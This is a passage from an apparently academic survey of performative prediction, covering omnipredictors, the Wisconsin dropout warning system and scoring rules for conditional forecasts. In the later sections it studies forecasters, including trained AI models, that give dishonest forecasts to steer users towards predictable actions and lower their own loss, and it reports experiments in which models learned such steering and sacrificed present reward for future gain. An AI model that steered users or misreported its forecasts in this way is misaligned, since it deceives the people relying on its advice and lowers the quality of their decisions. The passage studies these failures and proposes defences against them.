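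E[ℓ(b, y)] ≤ E[ℓ(b, ỹ)] + ε ≤ E[ℓ(h, ỹ)] + ε ≤ E[ℓ(h, y)] + 2ε.

These are the same steps as for ordinary omnipredictors. Condition 2 gives the first inequality, and condition 1 gives the last. The proof uses only one side of each condition, so the guarantee is no weaker if the model overestimates the loss from the decisions it recommends or underestimates the loss from a rival rule.

The audit-and-correct algorithm for ordinary omnipredictors also works here, with one main change. When a rule fails one of the conditions, the algorithm corrects only the forecasts for the decisions the rule would make. With ε = 0.05, four corrections in the school example raise the forecasts for a = x from 0.5 to 0.7, and another four lower those for a = −x to 0.3. For losses between 0 and 1 and k possible decisions, the algorithm makes at most k/ε² corrections, or 800 in this case.

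This also proves that simple performative omnipredictors exist. For any family of bounded losses and any benchmark class, there is one whose size depends on ε, the number of decisions and how hard the losses and rules are to compute, but not on how complicated q is. In the proof, a correction may use the current best response, which requires a forecast for every decision. If the program called its previous version separately for each forecast, its size could multiply by k with every correction. Kim and Perdomo prevent this by having each version calculate the forecasts for all k decisions at once.

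### Learning from randomly assigned decisions

To check the two conditions, the algorithm has to know what would happen under rules that nobody has used. Kim and Perdomo's learning theorem therefore assumes data from a trial that assigns decisions at random. If each of the k decisions is equally likely, the average loss from using a rule h is

E[ℓ(h(x), y)] = k × E[ℓ(a, y) m],

where the average on the right is over the trial, and m is 1 if the random decision a happened to match h(x) and 0 otherwise. In the school example, the coin toss matches the rule a = x for half the pupils, and 30% of those pupils drop out. The average of (1 − y)m is therefore 0.15, and doubling it gives the correct loss of 0.3. The decisions don't have to be equally likely, as long as each one is possible for everyone and the analyst knows the probabilities.

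A single trial can evaluate a huge number of rules, which avoids running a separate trial for each one. By Kim and Perdomo's bound, about 71,000 people are enough to estimate every average loss to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, when there are two decisions, a million rules and 100 losses between 0 and 1. A million times as many rules would require only about 115,000 people.

Training the omnipredictor takes more data because its best responses change as the algorithm corrects it, and the proof uses fresh data to check them each time. This part of the data requirement grows as k³/ε⁴, so halving the error ε makes it about 16 times as large. Kim and Perdomo say they weren't looking for the tightest bounds.

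Searching for a rule that fails is an ordinary learning problem called cost-sensitive classification, in which different mistakes carry different penalties. Standard software often solves such problems well, although they are hard in the worst case. Running time grows in proportion to the number of losses, so a family of a billion losses would be impractical even if the trial had enough people.

### Using the model on a different population

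The people in the trial may differ from those who later use the model. Suppose 10% of the pupils in a trial live in rural areas, compared with 40% in the district that adopts the model. If we give each rural pupil a weight of 4 and every other pupil a weight of ⅔, the weighted trial has the same share of rural pupils as the district.

Kim and Perdomo show that the algorithm can prepare for a whole set of such changes by including the weighted losses in its tests. The district doesn't need to know which weights apply to it, because a pupil's weight multiplies the loss of every decision for that pupil equally and so doesn't change which decision is best. But preparing for these changes raises the bound on the model's size, which grows with the square of the largest weight and is 16 times as large in this case.

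The guarantee covers changes in the mix of pupils, but not changes in how a given pupil responds. If tutoring works in the city because the tutors there are better, reweighting the city's pupils won't show how well it would work elsewhere.

### What this adds to contextual bandits

Much of this resembles the contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees some features, chooses an action and observes the reward for that action only. Bandit researchers use the reweighting formula for off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one rule to estimate how another would perform. Off-policy learning uses such estimates to find a good rule. If a school already knows its loss and has data from a randomized trial, it can use these methods directly.

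A bandit algorithm usually receives a single reward, which combines what happened with how much someone wanted it. Kim and Perdomo keep the outcome separate from the loss, so one model, called an omnipredictor, can serve users with different goals. Someone who kept the trial data could also train a new rule for each goal, but with an omnipredictor they don't need to retrain, and they can share the model with users who can't see the data.

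The same flexibility helps people with harmful goals. A college that earns fees when students repeat a year could use the model to find the decisions that make them fail. Leaving the harmful loss out of the family of losses used in training gives little protection, because a model that correctly estimates a rule's effect on 1 − y also correctly estimates its effect on y. The model's owner could reveal only the best decision for an approved goal, but then other users could not choose their own goals.

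### How the assumptions can fail

People may change their features once they know how a predictor uses them. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. Kim and Perdomo's theory doesn't cover this case, because the model now changes x as well as y. They don't know what a model should learn then, since q(x, a) might no longer describe a stable relationship.

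A decision about one person may also affect someone else's outcome. Tutoring might work well in a trial with 100 pupils but poorly across a state that doesn't have enough good tutors. A counsellor who spends more time with one pupil has less for the others. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) also excludes such spillovers, though some other work on performative prediction allows them.

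The method works best with a short list of decisions. According to the bound for evaluating rules, a trial with 100 options would need at least 2,500 times as many people as a trial with two. Calibration also becomes harder with more options, because the best decision depends on a person's forecasts for all of them, so full calibration would have to check each combination of forecasts separately. If forecasts are rounded to one of ten values, two options give 100 combinations and six give a million.

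Kim and Perdomo therefore look for weaker conditions. The first condition holds for every bounded loss that depends only on the decision and the outcome, as long as the forecasts are right on average for each group of people who would get the same decision under a benchmark rule. The second condition is harder to check for all such losses at once, and a simple search could take time exponential in the number of decisions.

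They also consider only 0/1 outcomes, and say that extending the method is possible but technical. A school that cares about what pupils learn, not just whether they graduate, would need such an extension.

Random assignment is often the hardest requirement to meet. A hospital can't ethically toss a coin to decide who gets a treatment it knows works. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) point out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that regulations also stop lenders from setting interest rates at random to see who repays.

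### Learning without a randomized trial

Most organisations have records of past predictions and outcomes, but the predictions weren't random. If a school's predictor always gives the same forecast to pupils with the same features, the records can't show whether the features or the forecast led to the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of such predictions can't be identified without further assumptions, and they describe three situations in which it can be.

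The first case is when the predictions contain some randomness, such as noise added to protect people's privacy. Analysts can then estimate the effect of any prediction that a person might have received under the old system.

The second is when the predictor is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose an outcome is αx + βŷ on average, where ŷ is the prediction, and the predictor uses the formula ŷ = x + x². If the average outcome in the records is 1.5x + 0.5x², the x² term can come only from the prediction, so β is 0.5 and α is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. This relies on knowing that the direct effect of x is linear. If x² also affected the outcome directly, this calculation would give the wrong values for α and β.

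The third is when predictions come in categories, such as high and low risk. Pupils just above and below a cutoff are nearly identical, so a jump in their outcomes at the cutoff shows the effect of the label. Applying this result to pupils far from the cutoff requires assuming that the label has the same effect on everyone.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census data with simulated effects. Adding the recorded prediction to a model's inputs helped it forecast outcomes under a new predictor in all three situations, but made its forecasts worse when the effect couldn't be identified. They recommend recording every prediction and changing predictors gradually, because estimates become less reliable the further a new predictor is from past practice. Kim and Perdomo leave open the problem of training performative omnipredictors on such records.

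What staff did in response to each prediction also matters. Boeken and colleagues simulate a warning system that reduces the share of bad outcomes from about a half to about 1 in 33, because staff act on its warnings. A model retrained on the new records predicts a low risk for the same people, so staff stop helping them and bad outcomes become more common again. If the warnings affect outcomes only by changing what staff do, a record of those actions can make it possible to estimate the original risk. Boeken and colleagues show that without such information or a randomized rollout, the causal model alone isn't enough to correct the bias.

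A smaller experiment can at least test whether predictions matter. In *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026), the proposed test assigns predictions of 0 or 1 at random and compares the outcomes of the two groups. If the event happens with probability α₀ in one group and α₁ in the other, the estimated number of people needed in each group is

N = χ² [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

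where χ² is 3.84 for the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise in graduation from 70% to 75% would take about 610 pupils per group, and a rise to 71% would take about 16,000. But with groups of this size, the expected difference is only just significant, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Groups about twice as large would detect it 80% of the time.

The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. In the example with pupils who conform and pupils who rebel, it would detect no effect because half of each group would graduate, even though what the school says changes every pupil's chance of graduating by 40 percentage points.

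### Wisconsin's dropout warning system

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year, the system used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate whether each middle school pupil would graduate on time. It labelled pupils with a score below about 0.755 high risk, those between 0.755 and 0.815 moderate risk, and the rest low risk. The state recommended that schools help high-risk pupils first, but didn't require it.

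In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade. The system ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils.

The scores were badly calibrated, though. They consistently understated the chance of graduating, and more so for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have helped white pupils before others who were equally likely to drop out. Multicalibration is designed to prevent this kind of error.

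To estimate whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils within 0.01 of each cutoff, on either side. They included only districts whose staff logged in to the system at least once a year.

| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

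An effect of about 5 points would be valuable, since that is roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect. Even if the high-risk label raised the graduation rate of pupils who got it by 5 points, the state's rate would rise by only about half a point, because 11% of pupils were labelled high risk.

Earlier randomized trials of warning systems were also disappointing. One trial, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states, found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades. Another, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

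Wisconsin's system predicted who would drop out, but not what would help them. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) describes this as common in schools, which often choose whom to help using risk scores that ignore the available interventions. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. So nobody could learn from a decade of scores and outcomes how tutoring or counselling would change a particular pupil's chances. The comparison at the cutoffs estimates the effect of a label, which could have led to different kinds of help in different schools, or none.

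Perdomo and colleagues also question whether individual scores were necessary. They trained one model on all the features and another on features of the school and district only, then looked at the 11% of pupils with the lowest scores from each:

| | All features | School and district only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

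The full model was better at finding future dropouts. But if help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data on whole schools or districts would also be a much more actionable way to improve graduation. Schools could hire more teachers or improve their buildings, and just five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. However, this approach tends to miss struggling pupils in successful schools.

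The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed for groups such as non-white or low-income pupils, but they could check only pupils near the cutoffs. Help might do more for pupils close to graduating, which would favour the school-based approach, or for those furthest behind. A trial that randomly assigned specific kinds of help could measure these differences, and Kim and Perdomo's method could then use the results to choose whom to help and how.

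The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system in October 2023, saying it wanted to explore tools that would better meet schools' needs. The department reported that 92% of the state's pupils graduated on time in the 2024–25 school year, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10. The rate might have been even higher if schools had kept the system, so this result doesn't show that the system was useless.

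## Scoring forecasters whose advice decides what is done

A school that can't run a trial of tutoring could ask an adviser who already knows what tutoring does. The adviser would forecast each pupil's chance of graduating with a tutor and without one. A set of forecasts like this, one for each possible action, is called a conditional forecast. The school would then pick the better option and pay the adviser according to how the forecast for that option turned out. The difficulty is that the school sees the result of only one option, and the adviser's forecasts determine which one.

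### One forecast for each policy

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large wave is above ½. The wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it, so any single forecast becomes inaccurate once the government responds to it. A forecaster who states both of these conditional chances is right whatever the government does.

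This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only by changing the policy. The government's reaction therefore determines which of the two forecasts is tested, but not whether that forecast is true. Climate scientists similarly make separate temperature projections for each of several pollution scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues prove that if all we know is which things can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the listed actions. If people read that a wave is certain without distancing and choose to stay at home, the forecast also affects the outcome through their choice, and the forecast for "no distancing" can again make itself wrong.

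Describing the actions too coarsely has the same effect. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a diner who gets a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there, which would help the forecast come true.

### A lie that nobody tests

Conditional forecasts can all be true at once, but the forecaster may still have a reason to lie. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard example in 2010. An action either succeeds or fails, and the user takes whichever action has the higher forecast. Success has a probability of 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. Boeken and colleagues work the example with squared error:

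| | Honest forecaster | Dishonest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for action 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Forecast for action 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Action the user takes | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expected squared error | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The dishonest forecaster gets a lower loss because action 2 is more predictable, but halves the user's chance of success. Log loss, which the original example used, gives the same result, with an expected loss of 0.56 for lying and 0.69 for honesty.

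Keeping records wouldn't expose the lie, because the false forecast of 0.2 is about an action that the user never takes. The user takes action 2, which succeeds a quarter of the time, exactly as forecast, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

Hudson describes a hospital where patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. Honest forecasts lead the hospital to give the care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely says that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it, and the expected squared error falls to 0.09.

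Decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, have a related problem. Traders forecast the result of each action, the user takes the action that looks best, and the organisers cancel the trades on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's estimate of the chance of a profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that the true chance for solar is 1/3.

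Traders earn money by reducing the market's squared error. If this trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company picks wind, the organisers cancel the solar trades, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company picks solar and the trader earns 1/9 on average. In this case the trader steers the company towards the action that the market was most wrong about rather than the most predictable one.

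### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Othman and Sandholm's theorem assumes a single forecaster, a user who always takes the action with the best forecast, and a symmetric loss, meaning one that stays the same when the outcome labels are swapped. Under these conditions, no loss can both lead the user to the best action every time and give the forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about that action.

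Let H(q) be an honest forecaster's expected loss when an action succeeds with probability q. If the loss gives a strict incentive for honesty, H is strictly concave, and if the loss also treats success and failure symmetrically, H(q) = H(1 − q). H therefore peaks at q = ½, so the forecaster would prefer an action that succeeds a quarter of the time to one that succeeds half the time.

A symmetric loss is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to say which outcomes are good. Dropping symmetry still leaves a problem when the user always takes a single action. No loss can then strictly reward honesty about the other actions, because nobody sees what they would have led to.

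Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result, for users who might respond to forecasts in any way. Suppose that, in the example above, the user takes action 2 only if the forecast for it is exactly 0.3. A forecaster who reports 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.19, which is still below 0.25, so the forecaster now does better by lying even about the action that the user takes. Making the decision partly random doesn't fix this. If a forecast of 0.3 raised the probability of action 2 from 10% to 90%, lying would still lower the expected squared error, from about 0.244 to 0.196.

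Few people would respond to a forecast so oddly. But the theorem covers squared error, log loss and any other proper loss that meets a mild condition. A designer therefore has to either know something about how the user will respond or do more than score one forecast against one outcome.

### Giving every action a chance

One solution is for the user to leave every action some chance of being the one taken. If the forecasts lead the user to take action a with probability r(a), the user divides the forecaster's loss by r(a) whenever a comes up. In terms of L(p, q), the expected loss from forecasting p when the true probability is q, the forecaster's overall expected loss is then

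Σ r(a) × L(p(a), q(a)) / r(a) = Σ L(p(a), q(a)),

where the sum runs over all the actions. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. What remains is the total loss from forecasting every action separately, and honesty minimises each part of it.

Suppose the user in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the action with the better forecast 99% of the time. An honest forecaster then has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Reporting a probability of 0.2 for action 1 raises the expected loss by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09.

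Chen and colleagues compare the user to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question from each exam. If some questions are more likely to count, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark on the chosen question by its chance of being chosen. Each student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

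They also prove that a decision market needs this kind of randomness. If an action has no chance of being tested, two traders who disagree only about that action expect the same loss from any given report, so no loss function can strictly reward both for honesty. Exceptions exist with a single forecaster, but they are too rare to be of much use.

The user must therefore leave some chance of taking actions that everyone knows are bad. A hospital, for example, could hardly promise to withhold intensive care from one patient in a hundred to keep its forecaster honest. The chance can be tiny, but then the adjustments to the loss are huge. At a probability of 1%, the user must multiply the loss by 100, so the forecaster's score depends heavily on rare events. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training a model this way takes more data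 as the probabilities shrink.

### Giving the forecaster a stake in the result

A user who doesn't want to randomise can pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe this as giving an expert shares in the user's project. The forecaster's loss is then proportional to the user's loss, as with the decision losses that are proper when actions don't affect the event. In the two-action example, a forecaster with the loss 1 − y, where y is 1 for success, expects a loss of 0.5 from action 1 and 0.75 from action 2, and so wants the user to take action 1.

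This makes the forecaster recommend an action honestly, but it doesn't make them report honest probabilities. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would lead to the same action as 0.5 and 0.25, with the same loss to the forecaster, so the user would learn what to do but not how likely it was to work.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the user can learn more by selling the shares at rising prices. Suppose a share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the user sells it in tiny slices, with a price that rises steadily from 0 to 1 per share. An expert who thinks the chance of success is p will buy until the price reaches p. This gives the expert a fraction p of the share for a total of p²/2, so the expert's loss is

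p²/2 − py.

Doubling this and adding 1 gives (p − y)² + (1 − y), which is squared error plus the steering loss. An honest forecaster's expected loss under the sum is 1 − q², which falls as q, the chance of success, rises. In the two-action example, the expected loss is 0.75 for honesty and 0.94 for the lie that leads to action 2. Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the sum treats success and failure differently.

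With more than two outcomes, the only number the expert has an incentive to report honestly is the expected utility of the recommended action. Suppose one action pays 50 for certain, and another pays 0 or 100 with equal probability. If an honest expert had a lower expected loss with the certain payment, the expert would still recommend it if it fell slightly below 50, even though the other action would then be better. To prevent this, an honest expert's expected loss must be the same for all actions with the same expected utility. But then the loss can't strictly reward a correct description of the actions' risks. An expert who is certain that an action will pay 50 has the same expected loss after reporting equal chances of 0, 50 and 100.

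Chen and colleagues prove that a user can get an honest recommendation in this general way exactly when some convex function of the outcome probabilities represents the user's preferences. This condition holds for anyone who maximises expected value, but not for someone who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either one.

Paying for results also requires the user to measure how good the result was. Hudson objects that this is often hard, and that the measurement can fail if the outcome changes what the user wants or the user's ability to report it. For example, an adviser with a stake in customer satisfaction might recommend whatever produced the best survey answers.

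Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when several experts advise on a project, none of them should be able to bet against it, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice. Without such bets, traders lose their usual way to correct an overoptimistic market.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues show how to get an honest forecast of the whole range of outcomes for the chosen action if the user knows that no two actions are nearly tied. Put the user's loss and a strictly proper loss on scales from 0 to 1, and suppose the expected user losses of any two actions differ by more than Δ. The forecaster's loss is

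user's loss + Δ × proper loss.

Leading the user to a worse action raises the first term by more than Δ on average, but can lower the second by at most Δ. The forecaster therefore minimizes its expected loss by leading the user to the best action and giving an honest forecast for it.

In the two-action example, the user's expected losses differ by 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. With squared error as the proper loss, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55 for the honest report and 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1875 = 0.7875 for the lie.

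This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, which has to hold even when two actions are almost equally good. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a user might know the gap between the actions in decisions such as whether to have a risky operation or run a bold marketing campaign, where the stakes are high either way. If the gap might be small, the reward for accuracy must be small too, and a forecaster may not think accuracy is worth the effort. The method also gives the forecaster no strict incentive to be honest about the actions the user rejects.

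### Charging only for the forecaster's error

Boeken and colleagues propose a loss that penalizes only the forecast's error, (p − q)², which they call the divergence, and leaves out the event's unpredictability. The user doesn't know the true probability q, but can estimate the error without bias by observing the same action at least twice under the same forecast.

With two independent observations y₁ and y₂, their formula reduces to the product

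(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Each factor averages q − p, and because the observations are independent, their product averages (q − p)². If p is 0.5 and one attempt succeeds while the other fails, the charge is −0.25, which means the forecaster receives a payment. An honest forecaster's charges average zero no matter how unpredictable the action's outcome is. With more than two observations, the formula averages this product over every pair. Boeken and colleagues also give a version for continuous outcomes.

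The estimate can be very noisy without changing the forecaster's incentive, because the forecaster cares only about its average. Unlike the inverse-probability method, this method doesn't require the user to know how likely each action was. It can work even if the forecast affects the outcome other than through the action, as long as a correct forecast exists.

But removing the reward for steering doesn't create a penalty for it. In the two-action example, the honest forecaster has an expected charge of zero. So does one who says 0.2 for action 1, because the user then takes action 2, and the forecast for that action is correct. A forecaster with any other reason to prefer action 2 could therefore lie without raising their expected charge. To prevent this, every action must have some chance of being tested. The method also needs repeated cases, so a hospital with many similar patients could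 use it, but a government facing one pandemic could not.

Boeken and colleagues prove that training a model once to make conditional forecasts, one for each possible action, gives correct forecasts if every action keeps some chance of being tried, the forecast affects outcomes only through the action, data are unlimited, and the model is flexible enough. Retraining on new data then changes nothing, whereas retraining a model that makes a single forecast can take many rounds or never converge.

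### Auditing the forecaster

Another approach is to audit the forecaster's honesty directly, for example by demanding the documents behind an economic forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this for a single forecast that pulls the true probability towards itself. If the probability would be q without the forecast's influence, a forecast of p changes it to αp + (1 − α)q. An audit is more likely to catch larger misreports, and the expected penalty can be written as k(p − q)².

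Adding audits to a proper loss makes the forecaster more honest, but never completely honest unless q is 0, ½ or 1. As with the error term in squared error, the penalty for a small enough lie is smaller than the gain from moving the outcome. With squared error, the best forecast is

q + α(2q − 1)/(2k + 2 − 4α),

provided that the denominator is positive and the result is between 0 and 1. For the pupils with poor attendance discussed earlier, α is 0.2 and q is 0.3. The best forecast rises from 0.233 without audits to 0.275 when k is 1 and 0.296 when k is 10.

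Chan finds the same problem when confident forecasts make an event less certain, for example when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. The forecaster then understates the probability of the more likely outcome instead of exaggerating it.

The solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary minus any audit penalty, instead of rewarding accuracy. Only the penalty then depends on the forecast, and the forecaster minimises it by being honest. Audits could have an extra use with conditional forecasts, because documents might show that the forecaster lied about an action that nobody took.

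The weakness of an audit penalty is that the auditor must know how far the forecast is from the true probability. An auditor who always knew this could replace the forecaster. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution uses a second forecaster. Both give a forecast for every action, the user picks one action, and each forecaster's loss is their own proper loss minus the other's. With squared error, the first forecaster's loss is

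(p₁ − y)² − (p₂ − y)²,

which averages (p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)². The unpredictability cancels, as it does with estimated divergence, but here the user needs only one observation. With more than two forecasters, each one's loss is compared with the average of the others'. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the forecasters' losses always add up to zero.

The user also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, the user considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. If all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and everyone is honest about it. An equilibrium here is a set of reports that no forecaster can improve on by changing only their own. The proof has three steps:

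1. A forecaster who is honest about every action has an expected loss of at most zero, whatever the others say. The losses add up to zero, so in equilibrium everyone's expected loss is exactly zero.
2. Suppose someone overstates a bad action and the user takes it. A rival could report the truth about that action without changing the user's choice, because the user considers only the most favourable forecast. The rival would then have a loss below zero, which can't happen in equilibrium.
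3. Suppose someone understates the best action. A rival could report the truth about it, the user would take it, and the rival would again have a loss below zero.

In the two-action example, if both forecasters falsely report 0.2 for action 1, the user takes action 2 and both have a loss of zero. This is not an equilibrium, because either forecaster could report 0.5 instead, which would lead the user to take action 1 and give that forecaster a lower expected loss of −0.09.

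Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric loss can give this guarantee, so a designer is unlikely to create it by accident. The user has more freedom in how to combine the forecasts. With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts works for anyone who maximises expected utility. With three or more, one honest forecaster may not outweigh the others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, shows that averaging still works if forecasters can team up against a liar, or if the user occasionally leaves one of them out of the average at random.

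Competition alone gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about rejected actions. A user could fix this by always taking an action that the forecasters disagree about, but then the slightest error in a forecast could lead to a terrible choice. A safer option is to randomise among the actions that the user would seriously consider. Hudson proves that, under some conditions on how the user randomises, the forecasters will be honest about all of these actions. The user never has to try the worst actions, as they would with inverse-probability weights.

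The user can also search a long list of detailed plans by splitting it in half, asking which half contains the best plan, and repeating with that half. A million plans would take about 20 comparisons. This makes it practical to describe plans in enough detail that the forecasts have little influence except through the choice of plan.

### When the forecasters know different things

Hudson's theorem depends on the forecasters having the same information. Suppose both know that action 1 succeeds half the time. Only the first knows that action 2 succeeds 40% of the time, and the second's best estimate is 25%. If both are honest, the user takes action 1 and the forecasters tie. But the first can claim that action 2 has a 51% chance of success. The user takes it, and the first forecaster's expected loss is

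(0.51 − 0.40)² − (0.25 − 0.40)² = −0.0104.

The first forecaster benefits from the lie because it leads the user to the action that forecaster knows more about. The trader who steered the company towards solar energy did something similar. Human experts usually know different things, which is often why people consult more than one. Shared mistakes are also a problem, because forecasters who make the same error tie and have no reason to correct it.

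The assumption is more plausible for AI forecasters, Hudson's main concern, because both forecasters can be copies of one model. Hudson tested this in an artificial setting with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user chose actions at random, with a higher chance of picking those with higher predicted utility. Hudson trained the models on log loss and designed the training to reward them for influencing the choice.

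Without competition, the models became most accurate about the actions the user took, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and utility kept rising, whether a model competed against an identical copy or against a version that made slightly different predictions because parts of the network were randomly switched off.

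In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy reduced the steering about as much as removing the reward for it. Competing against a slightly different version reduced it faster and further, and gave the user higher utility. The results were similar with squared error and with more than two forecasters.

These experiments are encouraging, but they don't test the hardest cases. The competitors were versions of the same model, so they had learned from the same data. The simulated user also gave every action some chance, at least in the main experiments, so any of the models' forecasts could be tested. A user who always takes the best-looking action would leave the forecasts for the other actions untested.

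### What each method requires

| Method | What the user needs | What the forecaster has a strict reason to report honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weights | A known, positive chance of taking every action | The forecast for every action |
| Payment by results | A measure of how good the result was | The best action, and its expected utility if shares have rising prices |
| Results plus a small proper loss | The same measure, and a known gap between the actions | The best action and its forecast |
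| Estimated divergence | At least two observations of each action taken, under the same forecast | The forecast for any action that the user might take |
| Fixed pay with audits | An auditor who can detect misreports | Any forecast that the auditor can check |
| Zero-sum competition | Two or more forecasters with the same, correct information | The best action and its forecast |

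## Models rewarded for their actions and their stated confidence

The methods in the last section guard against forecasters who choose their reports to minimise their expected loss. A person paid according to the loss may well do that. Whether a trained model does so depends on the training method as well as the loss, so two methods that use the same loss can produce different forecasts.

A model trained on old school records gains nothing from forecasts that would have discouraged a teacher, because the outcomes are already fixed. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a model trained this way could learn a lot about the world without learning to change it through its forecasts.

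### Training that leaves out the forecast's effect

Training on live outcomes can also leave out the effect of the forecast on the outcome. For the pupils with poor attendance, a forecast of p makes the true probability of graduating q = f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p. A standard algorithm makes a forecast, observes the outcome y, then moves p slightly in the direction that would have reduced (p − y)², treating y as fixed. The slope of (p − y)² is 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − q), so the moves average zero only where p = q, at the fixed point 0.30.

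If the algorithm also took account of how p changes the outcome, the slope would be

2(p − q) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

At 0.30 the first term is zero but the second is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the algorithm would keep lowering the forecast until it reached 0.233, the dishonest forecast with the lowest expected squared error. Programmers call leaving out the second term a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson show that with a stop-gradient and small enough steps, a forecast that starts near a fixed point will converge to it if the slope of f there is below 1.

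Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tries various outputs and makes those that earn a higher reward more likely, whatever the reason for the higher reward. (A reward is a loss with its sign reversed.) If the algorithm tried forecasts of 0.233 and 0.30 on enough pupils, it would learn to produce 0.233 more often. Treutlein and Hudson note that two common forms of reinforcement learning, policy gradients and Q-learning, can both restore the missing term this way. The incentive is weak in this example, so the algorithm would need to try each forecast on roughly 50,000 pupils before the difference in reward stood out from chance.

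### Other routes to steering

Hudson describes ways steering could arise even if the training algorithm ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the lowest expected loss, because its designers built it to or it learned to. Developers might also try several models and keep the one with the lowest loss, which favours models that make outcomes more predictable. A model trained on old records might start to steer once people use it and its forecasts can affect outcomes. On old records, a model that optimises only for accuracy and one that would lower its loss by any available means can make identical forecasts, so training can't distinguish them.

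*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the effect of selecting between models. In one test, a model predicted two random numbers, each with mean 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other exactly 0 in the next round. This raised the expected squared error in the current round by at least 0.25 but allowed a lower loss in the next.

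In another test, a model repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered the current round's reward by half a point and raised the next round's by one point. The training algorithm was supposed to optimize only the current round's reward, so the model should have learned not to cooperate.

With ordinary training, the models almost never sacrificed present reward for future gains. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often learned to make the sacrifice, even though the loss and rewards had not changed.

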